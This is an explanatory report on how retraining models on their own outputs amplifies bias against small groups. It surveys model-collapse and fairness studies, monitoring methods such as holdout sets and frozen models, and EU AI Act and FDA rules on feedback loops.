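Sampling preserves a group's share of the data only on average. If a model uses an expression from a minority dialect in one text in 1,000, and generates 1,000 texts to train its successor, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the expression. The successor then has no example to learn from, and the expression is permanently lost unless people supply new text that contains it.

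*Model collapse* is the gradual loss of quality and variety in models trained repeatedly on generated data. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes it mainly to a progressive loss of information about the real data. Rare cases usually disappear first, so the loss can affect small groups most.

Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, tested how repeated training on model output affects different groups. In one set of experiments, each image classifier learned from labels assigned by its predecessor. In another, each image generator also learned from pictures made by its predecessor. The experiments used two collections of digits, coloured to create artificial groups, and two collections of faces. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the classifiers predicted whether people had rated the celebrity attractive. On FairFace, which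 is balanced by race and gender, they predicted gender.

Over 40 generations of digit classifiers, accuracy fell by 10–15%. In one of the digit collections, two measures of unfairness each rose by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The first is the gap between groups in how often they get the favourable label. The second, the *equalised odds* gap, compares how often the classifier correctly gives each group the favourable label and how often it wrongly does so, and takes the larger of the two differences.

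Compared only with its predecessor, each classifier still looked almost 100% accurate, with an equalised odds gap close to zero.

The generators deteriorated faster. Their images stopped being useful for training after 15 generations for one digit dataset, five for the other, and one to five for the faces. In CelebA, the smaller gender group's share of the generated images fell to 0%.

It is hard to predict which group will lose out. In one digit collection, the pictures came to resemble an 8, whatever digit they were meant to show. The 8 happened to belong to the favoured class, so the classes became unbalanced but the colour groups did not. In FairFace, the generated faces deteriorated badly, but the groups stayed balanced. The group counts also depend on software that sorts the generated pictures, and its results are less meaningful when the pictures are blurred.

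Some of the harm came from poor initial models rather than from feedback. The first CelebA generator misrepresented the original photographs so badly that classifiers trained on its images performed close to chance from the start. FairFace classifiers began at only 57% accuracy on a two-choice question and fell to chance within ten generations.

### Choosing balanced training batches

Wyllie and colleagues' remedy, called STAR, changes which examples the model is trained on. It comes from *algorithmic reparation*, the idea that algorithms should help redress past discrimination instead of only treating groups alike from now on. For each small batch of training data, STAR draws more examples than it needs, sorts them by group and label, and takes the same number from each combination where possible. If a combination runs short, STAR fills the remaining places at random.

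For a batch of 100 examples with two groups and two labels, the target is 25 examples of each combination. In most of the experiments, STAR could draw 25% extra, or 125 examples in total. If a combination makes up 10% of the generated examples, about 12 or 13 of those 125 will belong to it, so STAR can raise its share of the batch from 10% to only about 12.5% in one generation. STAR cannot add examples of a combination that the generator no longer produces.

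STAR reduced unfairness in chains of classifiers for both digit collections and for CelebA. It didn't help with FairFace, because the generator rarely produced faces from six of the seven racial groups. In the digit collection whose pictures turned into 8s, it narrowed the gap in favourable labels but widened the equalised odds gap after generation 15. This is partly because equalised odds is measured against the original labels, so deliberately giving a disadvantaged group more favourable labels counts as error.

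In chains of generators, balancing the generator's data usually worked better than balancing the classifier's. But a small group's pictures then pass through the faulty generator more often and can pick up more of its mistakes. The researchers acknowledge that equal shares are an arbitrary target, and that they can't claim to have achieved justice without studying a real use.

### Gender gaps in generated biographies

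*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, published in August 2026, tests a small open language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. The researchers repeatedly trained it on 27,752 short biographies divided equally between 28 professions. The original biographies come from Bias in Bios, a collection written by people. The model produced synthetic ones by either continuing the first 30 tokens (words or parts of words) of a real biography or writing a new one after seeing three real examples. In each round, the new biographies replaced the previous synthetic ones.

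To measure bias, the researchers gave the model real biographies it hadn't trained on and asked it to choose between two professions, such as attorney or paralegal. For each of 28 professions, they compared its accuracy on men's and women's biographies. They combined the gaps by squaring them, averaging the squares and taking the square root, which gives large gaps extra weight. They also tested the model on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%.

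| Rounds after the first training on human text | Human text only: gap, MMLU | Continued biographies: gap, MMLU | New biographies: gap, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2, 42.1 | 13.2, 42.1 | 13.2, 42.1 |
| 1 | 12.6, 40.3 | 15.8, 42.0 | 16.4, 40.6 |
| 2 | 11.3, 38.2 | 15.4, 39.5 | 18.8, 38.8 |
| 3 | 12.4, 36.3 | 15.9, 35.5 | 15.6, 29.2 |
| 4 | 12.6, 34.6 | 20.4, 33.8 | 13.9, 26.9 |
| 5 | – | 19.4, 32.1 | 13.5, 24.6 |

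The gap is in percentage points and MMLU is the percentage of correct answers.

After one round of training on continued biographies, the gap had grown by 2.7 points while the MMLU score had hardly changed. This supports the paper's main finding that unfairness appears before ordinary measures of quality decline. MMLU scores also fell with training on human text, so much of the decline probably came from training repeatedly on nothing but biographies. The gap did not grow with human text, which suggests that the synthetic biographies caused the increase.

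Results for individual professions show how this could affect a hiring tool. After five rounds of training on continued biographies, the model's recognition rate was 49 points higher for male attorneys than for female attorneys, up from 21 points. It more often mistook the women for paralegals. Its recognition rate for male nurses was 43 points lower than for female nurses, up from a 9-point gap, and it mistook more of the men for physicians.

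With newly written biographies, the gap peaked after two rounds and then shrank almost to its original size. But the model had also become less capable. By the fifth round, it did no better than guessing on MMLU, and its accuracy on professions had dropped from 80% to 72%. The gap can shrink because a model gets worse at recognising everyone's profession, so a developer has to check accuracy as well as the gap.

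The researchers also restarted training from an earlier version of the model in every round, so that only the synthetic text carried over. The gap still grew to between 14 and 20 points, but MMLU scores fell less. Restarting alone therefore doesn't remove the bias if the next model trains on biased text.

The paper also makes a weaker argument, based on perplexity improving while fairness got worse. With continued biographies, perplexity fell from 16.1 to 10.6. But the researchers measured perplexity on each round's own training text, so the improvement may mean only that the text had become easier to predict. Perplexity also fell, to 12.0, when the model trained on human text alone.

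The amount of growth is also uncertain. Three professions (attorneys, nurses and pastors) account for 57% of the squared total in the final round with continued biographies, and some results vary widely between rounds. The model recognised men who worked as fashion models 21 points less often than women in round four and 24 points more often in round five. Other tests of bias gave conflicting results. The score on one roughly doubled over the five rounds, while the share of sentence pairs in which the model preferred the stereotype rose from 58% to 61% and then fell to 56%. A larger model might also behave differently.

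### Does human data or filtering solve the problem?

Developers can object that these experiments are unrealistic, because real training sets keep old human data, add new human data, and filter out poor text. This is fair criticism of the biography study, which discarded the human biographies after the first round of training, and of Wyllie and colleagues' harshest tests. When Wyllie and colleagues used an equal mix of real and generated data, the harm grew much more slowly.

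There is good evidence that keeping human data helps. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse no longer occurred when generated data accumulated alongside the original data instead of replacing it. However, *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* found that new human data slowed the decline but didn't stop it. According to *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025), a model trained on an accumulating mixture can still end up worse than one trained on real data alone, though collapse is avoidable if the share of synthetic data stays small.

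But these results are about overall quality and variety, and a model can do well on both while treating one group worse. Taori and Hashimoto's imSitu experiment is a more direct test, because it kept all the human labels and added new ones every round. The female share still reached 95–97%. Keeping human data limited what the loop could add, but it couldn't correct an error that the training method introduced again each time. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* also tested only models that sample their output, and the beam-search results suggest that always choosing likely answers is riskier.

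Filtering can help or harm, depending on what it removes. If a developer could detect and discard three quarters of the model-labelled items in a dataset with 80% model labels, that share would fall to 50%, and the limit on amplification would fall from five times the initial error to twice. Watermarks could make this possible, but only for output from systems that use them.

A quality filter is riskier because it needs a *reference*, a set of examples of good data. In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) study organisations, such as hospitals, that can't pool their records, so each has an incomplete reference. They prove that filtering against such a reference speeds up collapse, because the filter keeps examples that resemble the local data and removes cases that are rare locally but matter elsewhere.

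If a filter keeps 90% of generated texts in the standard language but only 60% of those in a minority dialect, the dialect's share of the texts falls from 10% to 6.9% after one round. If each new model reproduces the filtered mix and the developer filters again, the share falls to 1.4% after five rounds. Qiao and colleagues reduced the loss of variety by building a shared reference from several organisations' data without moving the raw records. This works only if at least one organisation has good data on the missing group.

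People also filter a model's output when they decide what to post. Taori and Hashimoto leave this out of their model and assume that everything the labeling model tags goes back online unchanged. If the women in the photographs corrected half of the wrong "nurse" tags, the share of nurses among the newly tagged pictures would be 83% instead of 100%. But someone who posts a picture of a woman they don't know may find "nurse" plausible and leave it, and the next model will learn from the tag as if a person had chosen it.

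## Monitoring retrained models, and what the law requires

A developer who can't tell people's tags from a model's has much the same problem as a lender who sees defaults rise and doesn't know whether the economy or its own interest rates caused the increase. *Concept drift* is any change over time in the data a model receives. Barboza (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, points out that most definitions of drift don't distinguish which part of the process behind the data has changed. According to Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, standard drift detectors can signal a change but can't determine whether the model caused it.

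### Decisions made without the model

The most direct check is to make a small, random share of decisions without the model. Suppose a bank charges a randomly chosen 5% of its borrowers the standard interest rate, and defaults among the other borrowers rise from 10% to 15%. Any rise in the random group is due to causes outside the bank, and the rest of the rise among the other borrowers is due to the bank's own pricing. If defaults in the random group rise from 10% to 12%, outside causes account for 2 of the 5 points and pricing for 3.

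In *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) call such a group a *holdout set*. Their main example is a score for the risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Doctors give aspirin to women with high scores, which lowers their risk. A model retrained on these women would therefore underestimate the danger of their risk factors. In the holdout set, doctors decide on treatment without a score, and the developer trains the next version on those patients. Women who had a score but no treatment are not a good substitute, because the score influenced the decision not to treat them.

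Women in the holdout set lose the benefit of the score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that going without a holdout set is often less ethical, because the errors then spread to everybody's score. They prove that with a holdout set, the total harm need grow only in proportion to N^(2/3), where N is the number of patients. Eight times as many patients would then mean about four times the harm, whereas a lasting error in everyone's score would cause about eight times as much. The proof assumes that more accurate scores lead to better care, which Wisconsin's dropout warnings suggest isn't always true.

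A holdout set is least informative about small groups. If it contains 1,000 borrowers and 10% default, the margin of error on the default rate is about 1.9 percentage points. For a minority with 100 borrowers in the set and the same default rate, it is about 5.9 points. The comparison also misses effects that reach everyone, such as people not applying because the bank refused their friends.

Some operators can't switch a model off for anyone, because other software depends on it. Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013), in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, instead add a small random number to each prediction before the system uses it. Nothing else in the world depends on that number, so if it affects the model's next prediction for the same case, there must be feedback. In the simplest version,

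strength of feedback = covariance of the next prediction with the noise ÷ variance of the noise,

and the standard error is roughly the natural spread of the next predictions divided by (spread of the noise × √number of predictions). With a natural spread of 0.5, noise of 0.1 and 100,000 predictions, the standard error is 0.016, so a feedback strength of 0.05 would stand out. With only 1,000 predictions about a minority, the standard error is 0.16 and the same feedback would be invisible.

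Wager and colleagues added artificial feedback to data from a search engine's classifier and used a more flexible version of the method to recover the feedback's approximate shape. Their method treats the model as fixed, so it can miss a feedback loop that works by changing what the next model learns.

Gower-Winter and colleagues assign predictions in a checkerboard pattern, swap them at regular intervals, and test whether the mix of incoming cases changes in response. In simulations without any feedback, the test raised a false alarm in up to 20% of runs, even though they had set its significance level at 1%. An operator would also find it hard to justify assigning loan decisions or diagnoses this way.

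### Frozen models, fixed tests and records

An operator can freeze an early version of the model and have it score the same new cases as the live version, without acting on the frozen version's scores. If the two versions increasingly disagree about one group, retraining has changed how the model treats that group. If the frozen version's average score for a group changes, the cases must have changed. The comparison doesn't show which version is right, or whether the live model's decisions caused the change in the cases.

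A fixed test set can show which version is right if its cases and labels come from outside the loop. It can't reveal errors about people unlike those in the set, and it becomes outdated as the world changes. Developers who use the same test to choose between many versions will gradually fit their models to it.

Records of how the model influenced its training data help to find the cause of bias. For each training example, the operator can store the model version, the score, the decision, the case's probability of being selected, and whether the person who supplied the label had seen the score. The operator can then retrain with and without the influenced examples and compare the results. A police department also needs the selection probabilities to discard or weight records correctly. But internal records cannot cover influence outside the operator's system, such as when someone reposts a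 chatbot's text under their own name.

Logging the gaps between groups at every retraining takes little effort, and it reveals slow trends that comparing each model only with the previous version would miss. But the operator has to know which group people belong to, and a gap calculated from biased labels can look misleadingly small.

### When accuracy improves and the gap widens

Suppose a company sells software that predicts which job applicants are qualified. Group A makes up 80% of applicants and group B 20%. Recruiters see the prediction before they decide, and their decisions become the training labels for the next version. Without the software, the recruiters would judge every applicant correctly, but with it they accept three quarters of its mistakes.

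Version 1 judges 85% of group A and 80% of group B correctly. By version 5, the figures are 92% and 72%. But the company measures accuracy by comparing predictions with recruiters' decisions. Of every 100 people in group B, version 5 misjudges 28, but recruiters follow it on 21 of them, so it appears to be right 93% of the time. For group A, it appears to be right 98% of the time. The company's figures for version 1 are accurate because it tested that version on decisions recruiters had made before they had the software.

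| Measure | Version 1 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, judged by recruiters' decisions | 84% | 97% |
| Gap between groups, judged by recruiters' decisions | 5 points | 5 points |
| Accuracy on an independent test set | 84% | 88% |
| Gap between groups on the independent test set | 5 points | 20 points |

Overall accuracy has improved because group A is four times as large as group B and its gain outweighs group B's loss. A log of group gaps based on recruiters' decisions shows no change. The independent test set reveals the problem only if the company breaks the results down by group and has enough cases. The margin of error is about 4 points with 500 applicants from group B. With 50 applicants it rises to about 12 points, which could hide the fall from 80% to 72%.

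To find the cause, the company can have recruiters judge a random sample of new applicants without seeing a prediction, then run both versions on that sample. If version 1 is still right about 80% of group B, the applicants haven't changed in a way that affects it, and retraining caused the drop. If version 1 has also fallen to 72%, the applicants have changed. The company can then train one new version without the labels from recruiters who had seen a prediction, and another on a random sample of all the labels, of the same size. If only the version without those recruiters' labels does better for group B, those labels are the likely cause.

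### How often to retrain

In the earlier loan example, where higher charges raise the risk of default, the gap in defaults comes within 0.1 points of its long-run level by the fifth version of the model. A bank that retrains monthly would reach that point in about five months, and one that retrains yearly in about five years, assuming it learns the outcomes of its loans before each retraining. Retraining less often gives the bank more time to notice the loop but doesn't change the gap's long-run level.

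Retraining less often also leaves ordinary errors in place for longer. If a fault appears at a random time and the next retraining fixes it, the fault lasts two weeks on average with monthly retraining and six months with yearly retraining.

A sensible limit on how often to retrain is how quickly the checks produce results. If the recruitment company needs 500 independently judged applicants from group B and gets 100 a month, that check takes five months, and monthly retraining would replace each version long before the result arrived. A fixed test set produces results immediately, so the company can use it to block a bad release. When it depends on the other checks, it can retrain more slowly. Cursor's five-hour cycle works partly because its users react at once, whereas a lender may wait years to learn that a borrower has defaulted.

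An operator that has kept the previous version of a model can undo a bad release without retraining, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the GPT-4o update. But records from the faulty version's time in use will still train the next version unless the operator has marked them for exclusion, and borrowers whose credit scores fell during that time will still have low scores. If a bias has built up over ten versions, the ninth is probably almost as biased as the tenth, so the operator should keep much older versions too.

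### The EU's rule on feedback loops

Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers feedback loops in high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must build these systems to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that "possibly biased outputs" will affect what the system later takes in. They must also ensure that any such loops are "duly addressed with appropriate mitigation measures". Recital 67, part of the Act's non-binding preamble, describes how bias in historical data can gradually grow once a system is in use.

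*It's complicated* (Meding, 2025) lists recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement among the high-risk uses. Most chatbots that learn from users' ratings would therefore fall outside the rule. The Act's requirements fall mainly on *providers*, which develop a system and sell it or put it into service, rather than on *deployers*, which use it. A bank that builds its own credit model is a provider. If it buys the model, the vendor has the duty, but the bank holds many of the records that would reveal a feedback loop.

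The rule doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, including the three above. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, it will apply from 2 August 2028.

Systems released before those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. It is unclear whether routine retraining counts as a significant change. The Act's preamble equates significant change with "substantial modification", which is roughly a change the provider did not plan for in its original assessment of the system. A model released before the deadline may never have had such an assessment. On a lenient reading, a lender could release a model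 in November 2027 and retrain it every month for years without coming under the rule.

The phrase "continue to learn" clearly covers software that updates itself, but it might not cover a model that staff retrain and release once a month. Article 10 would partly fill that gap, because it requires providers to examine their training data for bias, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". This requirement should apply to the data used to train each new version.

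Meding notes that the Act never defines "bias". *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) finds that the Act's provisions on robustness, which include the rule on feedback loops, are not specific enough. Article 15 sets no limit on how far a gap may grow, and doesn't specify whether to compare a new version with the previous one, the original or the outside world. A provider whose model matched its latest data could therefore argue that its outputs were not biased, even if the gap in that data had doubled since the first version.

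*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the rule into practical questions for providers, including whether the system learns from its own outputs, human feedback or past decisions, and how the provider keeps poor outputs out of later training. The European Commission must publish guidance on monitoring systems after release, including a template, by 2 September 2027, three months before the first deadline for providers.

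*Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems* (Deman, 2026), a student thesis, argues that the Act has a gap concerning emergent bias. The Act's wording supports this. Article 15 also requires protection against outsiders who tamper with training data, which could cover organised trolls, while the rule on feedback loops concerns biased outputs. Neither rule covers a model that absorbs a common prejudice from users who express it sincerely. The examination of training data under Article 10 could catch this, but only if the provider examines the new data before each retraining.

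The 2026 amendment makes some monitoring easier by letting both providers and deployers, under strict conditions, use sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. This could conflict with keeping a test set, labelled by ethnic group, for many years of retraining.

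### Planned changes to medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handles retraining by asking manufacturers to describe future changes before a device goes on sale, rather than by targeting feedback loops. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and what their effects will be. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. The guidance is not binding. According to the National Law Review, it covers software that updates itself as well as changes that staff make.

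*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update under such a plan to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease. The new version had to meet the same overall standards as the original device on a locked test set that shared no patients with the training data. For subgroups of patients, it could be worse than the previous version by no more than a set margin. The overall standard stays fixed, but if the subgroup margin were 2 points, ten successive versions could each pass and leave a subgroup up to 20 points worse off. Comparing each version with the original as well would prevent this.

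A model that makes self-fulfilling predictions can also pass a plan's tests if the test data come from patients whose treatment depended on those predictions. In the radiotherapy example, the hospital withheld treatment from patients with a poor prognosis, so the retrained model would pass an accuracy test on the hospital's new records. The plan therefore needs to specify where the test data come from and how doctors treated those patients.

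Few manufacturers use these plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one. Medical AI on the market is generally locked, according to *AEGIS*, a proposal for supervising medical AI that changes after release. Locking a model stops it from learning new bias, but the model can still become less accurate as patients and treatments change. *AEGIS* notes that the FDA's adverse event database can't capture such a gradual decline, because the decline isn't a reportable event.

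The EU similarly requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, unless the provider planned and documented the change in the original assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed that plan must be.

### Bias that nobody intended

A company can break discrimination law even if its model learned the bias from users. Under EU law, *direct* discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, such as sex or ethnic origin, and Meding notes that it requires no intent. *Indirect* discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage, unless the organisation can justify it by a legitimate aim and appropriate means. Most learned bias would probably count as indirect because, as Deman explains, most AI systems rely on data that correlate with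 a protected characteristic rather than on the characteristic itself.

These rules already apply, whatever happens in December 2027. Meding argues that they will remain important afterwards, because the AI Act mostly regulates the data that go into a system rather than its decisions. In 2025, Dutch and French equality bodies found that Facebook's delivery of job ads discriminated by sex, which shows that such bodies are willing to judge a system of this kind by its results.

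American law gives more weight to intent. Giannopoulos, Psalla and colleagues explain in *Fairness in AI* (2024) that *disparate treatment* requires intent, while *disparate impact* covers neutral practices that harm a protected group without justification. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act prohibits both in employment. In April 2025 the president ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, but the order didn't repeal the statute, and workers can still sue.

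Some state and city laws also apply to retrained hiring tools. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect on protected groups, even unintentionally. New York City requires an independent bias audit within the year before an employer uses an automated hiring tool, but a tool that its developer retrains every month could change a dozen times between audits.

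The hardest legal question is likely to be whether a business can justify charging one group more by citing a difference that it helped to create. A bank can argue that the group defaults more often, but in the loan example the bank's own charges widened the gap in defaults from 2 points to 4. A court would have to decide whether the bank's argument still holds, especially if a random sample of standard-rate loans would have revealed the effect of its charges.

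A claimant also needs evidence, but usually has no access to the company's comparisons between groups. The amended AI Act lets public bodies that enforce equality law request the documents it requires companies to keep. If a company recorded only overall accuracy, those documents may not show that the gap between groups had grown.
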